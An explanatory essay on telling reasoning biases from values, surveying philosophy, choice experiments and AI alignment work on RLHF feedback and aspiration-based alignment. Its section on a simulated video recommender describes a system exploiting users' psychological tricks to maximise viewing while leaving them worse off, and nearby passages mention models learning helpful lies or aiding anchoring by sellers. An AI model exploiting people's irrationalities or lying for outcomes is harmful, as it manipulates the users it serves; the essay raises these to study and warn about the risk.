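Even when we have agreed on a description and found a real conflict, we still don't know which part to change. In another of their studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, and their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place. A student who held both beliefs could become consistent by raising the lower number or reducing the higher one. She could find out which to do by counting the words in some novels.

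Maurice can't work out which preference to drop by counting anything. If he stops preferring home to Rome, he goes to Rome. If he stops preferring Rome to the mountains, he goes to the mountains. If he no longer minds looking like a coward, he stays at home. Each change would make his preferences consistent but lead to a different holiday, so an assistant that booked his trip "to resolve the inconsistency" would be choosing for him. Similarly, a person who makes the Allais choices could become consistent by taking the gamble both times or playing safe both times, and the independence axiom doesn't determine which.

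Formal work on Broome's ideas has the same feature. In *A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) distinguish requirements to be consistent from requirements to have a complete set of attitudes and from what they call closedness requirements. A consistency requirement alone rules out a combination of attitudes but does not determine which of them a person should give up.

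Tversky and Kahneman found no sign of a consistent system of beliefs beneath people's errors, because the same mental processes produce both good and bad judgements. They quote and disagree with the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". A helper might hope to correct biases by restoring the consistent preferences they distort, but if Tversky and Kahneman are right, some conflicts have no hidden answer to uncover.

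Judgments can also be consistent when something has plainly gone wrong. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, the bids were orderly, although high digits raised all of a student's bids together. Someone who looked only for conflicts among one student's bids would find little to correct.

### Beliefs, means and ends

The consistency test is easiest to defend in the case of the students who bet on the die. They wanted $25, and most of them chose a sequence that could never win unless the shorter one won too. We can see that they made a mistake without deciding whether $25 is worth wanting, and there is little reason to suppose that they cared about an extra green for its own sake. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students the arguments for each sequence, 76% accepted the argument for the shorter one.

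False beliefs are nearly as clear, though logic and probability theory often aren't enough to expose them. A man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him can fit everything they do, even their kindness, into a consistent story. A helper has to test his water, and must assume he would want to know the result. Most people would, even if they had nothing else in common with the helper.

Means are harder to judge because people often care about them too. Suppose a man wants to reach the hospital before visiting hours end but takes the slower of two roads. A passenger should tell him if he misread the map, but he has made no mistake if he chose that road because it runs along the sea and he needs ten minutes of calm before he sees his brother. The passenger can't tell from the route which is true, but can ask him.

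The test doesn't evaluate ends themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The mother who steers towards her daughter and an impartialist who steers towards the strangers can both have true beliefs about the two boats, rank every possible rescue without circularity, and satisfy independence. If the mother had thought there was only one stranger in the other boat, a helper could correct her by telling her that there were three. She might then turn round or hold her course, and neither choice would break a rule of logic or probability.

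## The person's own considered judgement

If logic leaves the mother free to turn round or hold her course, an obvious next step is to ask her. Once she is ashore and knows how many people were in each boat, she may stand by her choice, or she may wish she had gone to the strangers. The corresponding test would be:

*A disposition to reason or choose in some way is a bias if the person, after proper reflection, would disown its influence.*

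The person's own considered judgement looks like the best hope for a value-free test. Whether someone would disown an influence seems to be a fact about her psychology, like whether she would panic in a lift. The test relies on her own values, so a helper could apply it to a monk and a gambler without judging either way of life. It also gives plausible results in easy cases. A student who learned that two digits had raised his bid for chocolates would probably want to lower it, while most mothers would still want love for their children to guide them.

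The difficulty is in saying what makes reflection "proper", and philosophers and economists have given several answers.

### Versions of the test

Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose a man fears all dogs because one bit him when he was three. If the fear fades as he keeps reminding himself how rarely dogs bite, it was irrational. Brandt described the process as value-free reflection because nobody may use praise, blame or prestige to influence the result.

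In 1986, Peter Railton instead proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person, acting as an adviser, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Brandt's and Railton's accounts are both *informed-desire theories*. They rely on *idealisation*, which means replacing what people want now with what they would want if they were better informed, calmer or more consistent.

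Harry Frankfurt's 1971 version needs no extra information. He described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The craving is his in one sense, but he doesn't identify with it. Another addict might have the same craving and be glad of it. On this view, disowning an influence means having a *second-order desire* not to act on it.

Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, and may be no more the person's own than a first-order one. The man who watches game shows but approves only of documentaries may have picked up his approval from snobbish friends. Frankfurt later answered that what matters is whether someone is wholehearted, with no further wish to change. But a man who had fully absorbed his friends' snobbery would also be wholehearted.

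In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to work out what is better for a person from her choices alone. They record each choice together with its circumstances, such as the number a seller has just mentioned. On their method, one option is better for someone than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The woman who bid $9 for milk chocolate after a high number and $7 after a low one would buy the bar at $6 and refuse it at $10 after either number. At $8 she would buy it after the high number and refuse it after the low one, so the method can't be used to tell which is better for her.

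To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. If they step in front of a car, we shouldn't infer that they want it to hit them. Discarding choices works well when the misunderstanding is clear. For the woman at the auction, we would need evidence that the seller's number made her misjudge the chocolate. If both numbers did, we would have to discard both bids and find out what she offers when nobody mentions a number.

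### Savage's second thoughts

Economists have tested whether people disown their choices, mostly with gambles like those in Allais's problem. They often use Itzhak Gilboa's definition, which counts behaviour as rational for someone if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed.

Leonard Savage was the first person to take such a test. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais put his gambles to Savage over lunch, and Savage made choices that violated his own theory. He later set the gambles out as numbered tickets, reversed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He added that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

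In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) look for the error and can't find one of the kind economists need. Savage had understood the prizes and probabilities and hadn't acted against his better judgement. He had simply come to look at the gambles differently. When people compare an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million, the difference between 11% and 10% seems trivial. When they look at the tickets, they notice that ticket 1 pays $1 million under the first gamble and nothing under the second. Savage approved of the second way of looking, but other people may not.

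Savage's example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, until he reflects that he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage says the man has found an error. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, he doesn't explain why the second comparison is the correct one. The man may be careless with large sums, or too stingy with small ones.

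### What happens when other people reconsider

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people Allais's problem with imaginary money, and 59% made choices that break the independence axiom. These participants then read an argument for the axiom by a fictional Dr S, and the others read an argument for breaking it by a fictional Dr A. Dietrich and colleagues report that most people in both groups kept their original choices, and that Dr A was slightly more persuasive. With so few participants, this difference in persuasiveness means little.

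Bayle and colleagues cite a larger experiment, with real payments, that replicated this result. Of 60 participants who had broken the axiom and then read the case for it, 32 switched to obeying it. Of 87 who had obeyed the axiom and then read the case for Allais's choices, 31 switched to those choices. The share of all participants who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after the reading. The case for the axiom persuaded a larger share of its readers than the case for Allais's choices did, so participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. But an experimenter who had presented only the case for the axiom would have concluded that reflection leads people towards it.

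The experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), which Bayle and colleagues re-examined, avoided such arguments. The 110 participants, mostly students, first saw a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were their opposites, which make little sense. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants could have each rule applied to a real choice or make that choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries where they were likely to break the axioms, and could respond to each conflict by changing the choices, the rule, both or neither.

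On average, about 85% of participants adopted each axiom and about 10% adopted its opposite. Adopting an axiom didn't make people more likely to follow it. The table shows what they did about the conflicts. It also includes a later online experiment with 500 people on independence alone. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed both the choices and the rule.

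| Rule that the choices broke | Changed the choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their six opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The first two rows suggest that people recognise many violations of the axioms as mistakes. The last two rows weaken this conclusion for independence, because people who had adopted a senseless rule were just as willing to change their choices to fit it. Some of them may not have understood the rule, since people who scored lower on questions about the instructions adopted it more often. But if people will revise their choices to fit a senseless rule, revision alone can't show that they have recognised a mistake.

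People who scored higher on Nielsen and Rehbeck's ten-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers also weren't more inclined to side with the independence axiom. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. Tiredness may matter too. In a version of the laboratory experiment where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

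When Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, two axioms passed the comparison with their opposites. One was transitivity, and the other was that if you choose an option from three, you should still choose it when one of the rejected options is removed. They repeated the experiment for the second axiom with 451 Americans and found the same pattern, with smaller effects. This is fairly good evidence that people disown violations of some simple rules.

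Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the senseless rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They dropped the senseless rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" and let participants revise all their choices, whether or not there was a conflict. They also showed what each lottery would pay for the same random number, so that participants could see what they might regret.

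In one pair, the first lottery gives a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second gives the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it looks plainly worse. But one time in five, the number drawn pays nothing on the first lottery and €30 on the second. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

Herweg and colleagues found that nearly 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional, meaning that the participant kept breaking the axiom and ultimately didn't endorse it. They could classify only about half of their participants, and 52% of those deliberately broke at least one axiom. Independence wasn't among the four axioms they studied, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. But the presentation probably explains some of the difference. An experimenter has to decide whether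 to make possible regrets easy to see, and either decision may influence what people disown.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary choices about investing for retirement, then showed them where their choices conflicted with the axioms and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted almost all the axioms better. The exception was an axiom that Benjamin and colleagues describe as related to regret, which is one of the things people may reasonably care about when they break an axiom. Showing the students the axioms in steps small enough to seem self-evident may have helped them understand the axioms, but it may also have led them towards the experimenters' answer.

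### Regret as evidence

In everyday life, people often disown a choice by regretting it. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that regret is one of the main reasons we think of ourselves as having particular wants, usually the opposite of whatever we regret. He distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting a decision. A woman who sensibly took an umbrella and then lost it on the train may wish she had left it at home, but she needn't think she decided badly. Someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I did it" gives better evidence of an error.

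Treating such a remark as accurate is a normative assumption, because her behaviour alone doesn't show that she is right. People sometimes express regret because they think others expect it. A system could use examples that people had labelled as insincere to learn which statements to ignore, but Armstrong points out that the labels are only more human statements.

Armstrong also describes three versions of an anchoring experiment. In one, the buyer hears a random number. In another, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and in a third, the insult or compliment and the buyer's response are broadcast to the world. If all three affected the price by the same amount, Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He explains this by the stories people tell about themselves. Pride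 and shame can be part of these stories, but people see small, isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without becoming someone else.

This is a plausible account of how people reflect, but it is also a reason to be careful with the judgements they reach. If the woman at the auction really enjoys echoing numbers, she may disown the taste because it sounds silly, while someone from a culture that admired playful bidding might keep it. Armstrong accepts that different people and cultures would resolve such conflicts very differently.

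### Why consult an idealised person?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges theories on which the facts about value depend on people's responses. He starts with a case where idealisation makes sense. If you want to know the time from your watch, you have a reason to make sure its battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a weak battery could make the watch wrong. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch would be right however weak its battery was.

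Brandt and Railton want people to have true beliefs and think clearly before their desires count. If calm, informed people are better at detecting what is valuable, the reason for this requirement is the same as for the watch, but then what is valuable doesn't depend on what they want. If nothing is valuable apart from people's wants, it is less clear why Lonnie's informed wants should count for more than his actual ones. A defender who says the theory gives better results that way, because it recommends clear fluids and not milk, has already decided which results are good. In a test of bias, this would bring back the tester's values.

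David Sobel replied in 2009 that a theory based on desires has its own reason to require information, because people want things for what they take them to be. Lonnie wants something that will settle his stomach, and milk won't, so his craving for milk is a poor guide to what he favours. Enoch wasn't convinced, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply seems right about plain facts, at least for the purpose of helping someone. It is less successful with the other conditions, because being calm, imagining vividly and waiting a week can change how much people care about what they are choosing, as well as inform them about it.

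Another reply uses an analogy with colour. Whether a coat is blue may depend on how it looks to people, yet we take it to the window before deciding, because daylight is the normal condition for judging colours. So we can idealise the conditions for judging a colour even if the colour depends on how people see. But people broadly agree that daylight is the right light for judging a coat, and they have no similar agreement about the right mood for judging a love affair. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that idealisation can play several roles in such theories, and that both critics and defenders have overlooked this. He thinks the theories do need idealised attitudes, but not in the way most of their supporters suppose.

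### Facts in a different order

Even if reflection requires full information, a person's conclusions might depend on the order in which she receives it. Sobel and Connie Rosati both raised problems of this kind in the 1990s. Suppose a young woman is deciding whether to enter a convent. If she reads the memoirs of unhappy former nuns and then stays at the convent for a month, she may see its rules as a way of controlling people. If she stays there first, she may read the memoirs as the work of people who gave up too soon. She has the same facts in both cases, but the facts she learned first changed how she understood the rest.

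Some knowledge may also be impossible to combine. To know what it is like to live in a village without ever having wondered about the world outside, a person would have to forget everything else she knows. A fully informed version of her might also be a poor adviser. Sobel suggested that this adviser could look on her actual self's life as we might look on life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. Railton's adviser is supposed to want what is good for the actual person, but she may still see little good in that person's life.

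A defender can answer that we should trust only the judgements a person would reach whatever reasonable order they learned things in. The student would probably disown the influence of the digits whether he learned about anchoring before or after he learned about chocolate. This answer still works for the clear cases, but it leaves the test with no result for the woman considering the convent. Someone must also decide which orders are reasonable.

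### Is there a consistent person to recover?

Economists who want to help people without imposing values on them often try to work out what those people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. Critics call this *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. Even with unlimited attention, memory and powers of reasoning, he may still find the cake more tempting when it is in front of him, and he cannot work out by logic which display reveals what he really wants.

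This is a strong objection to the assumption that perfect reasoning would produce a single consistent set of preferences. But the man himself might still disown the display's influence. If he says he would like to choose his lunch by how healthy it is, a helper can use that without supposing he had a hidden preference all along.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how people reason, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences can be the ones a person would have if her attitudes were coherent, which avoids the strange psychology of an agent inside her. But attitudes can usually become coherent in more than one way, as Maurice's preferences about holidays could. If reflection led him to settle on one holiday, he might be forming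 a preference instead of discovering one.

Sugden concludes that economists should try to give people more opportunities to choose, without trying to satisfy preferences that nobody has expressed. But more opportunities won't always help someone whose inconsistent choices undo each other. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes Sugden's critique seriously and asks how economists could still avoid paternalism when people's choices are inconsistent.

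### The evening and the morning

At ten in the evening, a woman sets her alarm for six so she can go for a run. At six she turns it off and thinks setting it was ridiculous. The next evening she is annoyed with herself and sets it again. This happens every day, so whether she disowns the lie-in or the alarm depends on whether it is evening or morning.

Hyperbolic discounting, with its formula 1/(1 + kd), produces exactly this pattern. Suppose that d counts hours, k is 1, the lie-in is worth 10 to her at six, and the run is worth 18 at eight, when she would feel its benefits. At ten in the evening, the lie-in is 8 hours away and the run's benefits are 10 hours away, so their values are

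10/(1 + 8) ≈ 1.1 and 18/(1 + 10) ≈ 1.6,

and she prefers the run. At six in the morning they are

10/(1 + 0) = 10 and 18/(1 + 2) = 6,

and she prefers to stay in bed. With these numbers, her preference changes at half past four.

Steep discounting alone doesn't cause this conflict. If every hour of delay halved a reward's value, the run would be worth 4.5 to her at six. The lie-in would be worth more than twice as much as the run, both then and at every earlier moment. She would therefore never set the alarm or disown her lie-ins, so the test would find no bias in her, however unfit she became.

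For the woman who does set the alarm, we need a rule for deciding which of her judgements counts. Many people would choose her evening judgement, because she is calm then and isn't lying in a warm bed. But in the evening she also doesn't have to face the cold, so she is like a manager who volunteers a colleague for the early shift. In the morning she knows better how tired she is. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for discarding choices doesn't help, because she may understand both options perfectly at both times.

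Asking her at a seemingly neutral moment, such as Sunday afternoon, would not be fair, because that is far enough from six on Monday morning for the formula to favour the run again. Counting the hours she spends preferring each option has the same fault, since there are always more distant moments than near ones. If we ask her at eight, after a lie-in, she has already had the pleasure and feels only the drawbacks, so she would probably regret staying in bed. If she had gone for the run, she would be glad of it, because the effort would be over.

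We could also count only the judgements she holds both in the evening and in the morning, but her judgement about the alarm changes, so a flatmate who hears it ringing still has to decide whether to wake her. She could make the decision for him by choosing in advance which judgement should count. But she would choose whichever one she held at the time. In the evening, for example, she might put the clock on the far side of the room to make her evening judgement count.

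### Where the value enters

Once someone has fixed the conditions of reflection, the test's result is a psychological fact that depends on the person's values rather than the tester's. In this sense the test is *value-relative*. A helper can find that a monk would keep his vow and that another man would abandon the same vow, without having an opinion on celibacy. Of the tests that apply to choices, this one best keeps the tester's values out of the result.

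Relying on a person's considered judgement isn't value-free, because facts alone don't determine the conditions under which she should reflect. Someone has to decide how long she should reflect, in what mood, after which arguments and at what time of day. Letting her choose the conditions only postpones the problem, since she must make that choice under some conditions too. She may also approve of whichever way of reflecting she is using at the time, as when she endorses her evening judgement in the evening and her morning judgement in the morning.

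How much the choice of conditions matters depends on the case. The student would probably disown the influence of the digits under almost any conditions, so a helper can correct his bid while relying on little more than the value of respecting people's own standards. But choosing the conditions for the woman with the alarm clock amounts to choosing whether she runs, and a helper who decides what the woman considering the convent should read first may be deciding how she will live.

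Respecting people's own standards is also a value, and it can conflict with other values. The head teacher who favours her son for the music scholarship may think about it for a year and still want him to have it. By this test, her favouritism is a value. A helper whose only task was to serve her considered wishes would help her give him the scholarship over the child who played better.

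## What follows for AI if every test carries values

Every test considered so far needs a value judgement somewhere, even if only in choosing that test over its rivals. It doesn't follow that "bias" is just a rude name for values the speaker doesn't share, or that a clever enough AI system would find the line between biases and values by itself.

### Why the distinction survives

Engineers can't tell from measurements alone whether a bridge is safe. They also have to decide how much risk of collapse is acceptable, which depends on how they weigh lives against money. But safe bridges still differ from dangerous ones, and some safety standards are better than others. A bridge that will fall under the first lorry is dangerous by any standard that gives weight to lives.

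Biases can differ from values in the same way. Once someone has settled what matters, facts determine most of the verdicts. Under almost any set of values, a buyer would not want two random digits to influence his bid. People who disagree about the mother in the boat can therefore agree that the buyer is biased.

*Moral realists* believe that some things are worth caring about whatever anyone thinks. For them, a line between reasoning biases and values is correct if it relies on the correct values, and either the mother or the strict impartialist is mistaken. They can accept that every test carries values and conclude only that drawing the line takes ethics as well as psychology. A realist can also be unsure which values are correct and still believe there is an answer, just as a doctor can be unsure whether a lump is malignant.

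*Anti-realists* deny that such facts exist, but they needn't think every line is equally good. A woman who hates cruelty will probably still hate it after deciding that no fact makes it wrong. She can object that a proposed line relies on false beliefs or leads to results its own defenders would hate, but she can't say that a well-informed and consistent person with opposite values has overlooked a fact.

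A moral realist and an anti-realist might react differently if a very capable AI system concluded that partiality towards one's own children is a bias. The realist could treat this as evidence about partiality, if the system had seemed wise about other moral questions. The anti-realist would want to know which values the system had started from. In everyday work the difference matters less, because a realist can't look up the correct values and has to argue for them like everyone else.

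### Data, intelligence and human text

An AI can't distinguish biases from values using records of behaviour, because very different combinations of wants and errors fit those records equally well. Greater intelligence helps in applying a standard, but people who agree on every fact about the woman at the auction can still disagree about whether to shield her from the seller's number, so an assistant that knows the same facts needs something besides them to decide.

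A good enough reasoner could perhaps discover moral truths much as mathematicians discover theorems, as a realist might argue. But it would do so by thinking about ethics, so it would still be making value judgements. Its makers would also struggle to check the result, because people who disagree about the mother have no agreed way to check an argument that she was wrong, whereas mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

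A more practical reply is that language models have already learned the line between biases and values from human writing. Most would probably call the digits an error and say the mother acts out of love. This improves on systems that are given only choices, because a language model is unlikely to suggest that the woman at the auction hates chocolate and always acts against her own wishes.

But the people who wrote the text supplied the values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that learning human values must be "at least semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labels. Some of these assumptions seem too obvious to state, for example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Programmers may also add assumptions without realising it when they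 correct apparent errors or label data in ways that seem obvious to them.

A model learns from writers who disagree with one another. A large enough set of training text contains Cartwright's article on drapetomania and the replies to it, and psychiatric manuals from before and after the 1973 decision on homosexuality. A model trained on all of it can describe each of these views. For the model to act on one of them, someone has to choose whose judgements count, usually by paying people to compare the model's answers or by writing principles for it.

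Those people disagree too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested, at 49%. Of those who did, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who typically spent 13 minutes on about 20 questions, so their answers were quick rather than considered. But companies often train models on similarly quick judgements.

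Written principles don't remove the choice, because someone or something has to interpret them. In 2025, OpenAI used a model to rank answers by how well they followed its Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company acknowledged that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the document.

### A system that discounts biased feedback

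In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a system that has to separate biased judgements from sound ones. They worked with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

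The usual method assumes that people pick the better answer most of the time and otherwise make random errors. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β represents how reliable the person is. If the first answer is better by 2 points and β is 1, the person picks it 88% of the time. If β is close to 0, the person might as well toss a coin, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the choice. Developers normally use one β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues gave each comparison its own, using the formula

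β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, θ is a threshold, and k determines how sharply β falls as D passes the threshold. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. Because D is estimated for the answer the person chose rather than for the question, someone who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps nearly full weight, even though the problem misleads most people.

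They tested the method on two collections of questions. The smaller has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. The larger has 30,000 cases on 30 biases, and they used about 29,000 of those cases. They turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated people who picked the biased answer three times out of four.

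On the larger collection, a language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after ordinary training on the simulated choices, and 67.6% with the adjusted β. The table shows the results for other mixtures of biased and sound choices.

| Biased choices for each sound one | Sound answers after ordinary training | Sound answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
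| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller collection, 49.2% of the adjusted model's answers were sound, compared with about 9% or 10% for models with a fixed β. The adjusted model did 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant. The training had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

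These are large improvements, and for questions like the Linda problem there is little doubt that they are improvements. But they don't show that a language model can tell biased answers from sound ones without help. The creators of the two collections had already decided which patterns were biases, and Horter and colleagues chose k and θ to separate the sound answers from the biased ones as well as possible. For the larger collection, they also checked the language model's estimates against 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed the estimates where they regularly contradicted the labels.

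The labels mattered less for the smaller collection, where a stronger language model identified the more biased answer 98% of the time without needing such a check. This shows that the model had learned roughly the same standard as the people who wrote the questions, but not that the standard was right.

Most of the eight biases in the smaller collection concern estimates and probabilities, but one is the sunk cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose a man wants to buy a $6,000 engine for a boat that his father left half restored. He has already spent $12,000 on the boat, the unfinished hull is worth nothing, and the finished boat would sell for $4,000. A system trained to spot the fallacy might flag his plan as biased. But he may want to finish the boat because his father started it, and he might want that just as much if he had spent nothing.

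Horter and colleagues left stereotyping out of the larger collection because it reflects "social bias rather than a cognitive bias". This is a sensible way to limit a study, but it doesn't follow from any measurement. An employer who thinks women are bad at engineering may have misjudged the evidence, as a gambler does, and may also be treating applicants unfairly. Someone has to decide whether to classify the case by the mistake or by the unfairness. A company that adopted the same list of biases for a commercial model might discount feedback from people who had misjudged a sample size but give full weight to feedback from people who relied on stereotypes.

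They recognise that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is fair for the conjunction rule but weaker for the boat, because an experiment can show that past spending influences people without showing that it ought not to. They also assume that a bias hides a true preference, which may not always exist.

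### Aligning AI with aspirations

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers should align AI with people's aspirations, not their flaws, and that many flaws lie in preferences people hold quite consistently. Their main example is corruption. Where people get jobs and permits through personal connections, a model that follows local preferences would help its users arrange favours, and so help preserve a system that many of them would like to escape.

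They propose a minimum standard that no local preference may override. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, it should adapt to differences such as how much people rely on their families in old age. A value is open to this kind of adaptation if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and the system can follow either side without violating the minimum standard.

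The floor gives a better result than considered judgement in the case of the head teacher who wants her son to have the music scholarship. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that people apply rules predictably and impersonally, so the system shouldn't help her rig the award, however long she has thought about it. The mother in the boat doesn't break any such rule, and her choice seems to fall in the open area.

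They say that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy can be judged by reality and competence by outcomes, whereas views about gender roles can only come from adding up what people think. But someone must first choose which outcome to measure. They acknowledge this with the example of educational advice, which could be judged by later earnings, independence or civic cohesion. They answer that the user's goal decides which outcome matters, and that a dispute about the goal belongs in the open area. The assistant then has to know the man's goal before it can tell whether buying the engine is a competent way to pursue it, but his goal is what is in doubt.

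A benchmark also can't show that people ought to meet it. Kazeev and Phan concede that the choice of external benchmarks belongs to a tradition, though they think AI developers have already accepted it in practice. So choosing their floor involves values, but the floor is still much more definite than "what people prefer", and critics can see what to dispute.

They treat honesty as a limit rather than one benefit among others because a system that cared only about outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies. Overstating confidence in a treatment, for example, makes patients more likely to stick to it. Under their rule, a system talking to the widower who believes his wife felt no pain could choose when to speak and what to emphasize, but it couldn't falsely tell him that the hospital's records supported his belief.

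### What a mistake can cost

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender to show how much the distinction can matter. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, such as kinds of story, and another five describe the tricks that work on the user, such as cliff-hangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. If R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and T is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses, the user watches to the end with probability

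e^(−R² − T²).

The user gains 10 − 100R² from watching, and this depends only on the preferences. A gain of zero means watching is as good for the user as whatever they would otherwise have done.

A system that knew everything about its users and picked the video they were most likely to finish got them to watch to the end about 77% of the time. It left them worse off than watching nothing, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that picked the video closest to their preferences got them to finish only about 46% of the time, but their average reward was about +3. The average R², calculated from the formula, was about 0.124 with the first system and 0.07 with the second. Users break even at 0.1, so a fairly small shift away from what people enjoy was enough to turn a benefit into a loss.

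These results illustrate the danger but don't measure it in any real service, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas, the numbers, and which features were tricks. R and T play identical parts in the formula for watching, so swapping the two labels would completely change the rewards without changing any prediction about what users watch. A system that counted cliff-hangers as a preference would better serve a viewer who loves serials for their cliff-hangers, but no viewing record could show that a particular user was such a viewer.

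They conclude that an AI system that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, because it can exploit an irrationality without giving anything in return. This is a reason for caution about methods like the one Horter and colleagues developed. For example, a model that can recognise anchoring in feedback could also help a seller choose which number to mention.

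### Acting while people disagree

An assistant that has to deal with the man and his boat can't wait for philosophers to agree. Suppose it puts the chance that he is acting on a value at 20%, and the chance that past spending has misled him at 80%. Suppose also that overriding a value costs 10 and serving a bias costs 1. The expected losses are

refusing to order the engine: 0.2 × 10 = 2,

ordering it: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

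The assistant should order the engine, although it thinks he is probably making a mistake. With these costs, it should refuse only if the chance that he is acting on a value is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The sizes of the losses are value judgements. Someone who thinks people should be free to make their own mistakes will readily accept the 10. Someone who has watched a relative lose a house might set the loss from serving a bias at 5, which gives ordering the engine an expected loss of 4, so the assistant should refuse. The 20% also depends partly on values. The assistant could reduce its doubt about whether the man cares about finishing his father's work by learning more about him. But some of the doubt may be about whether such devotion deserves support when it leaves him short of money, and more information about him won't remove that.

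If a question would annoy him only a little, a loss of 0.1, say, and his answer would settle the matter, asking is better than ordering or refusing. The two best-known documents by AI companies on how their models should behave recommend something close to this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, says that acceptable forms of reliance on the model are those a person "would endorse on reflection". It applies that phrase to reliance, not to every choice a user makes. Elsewhere it warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

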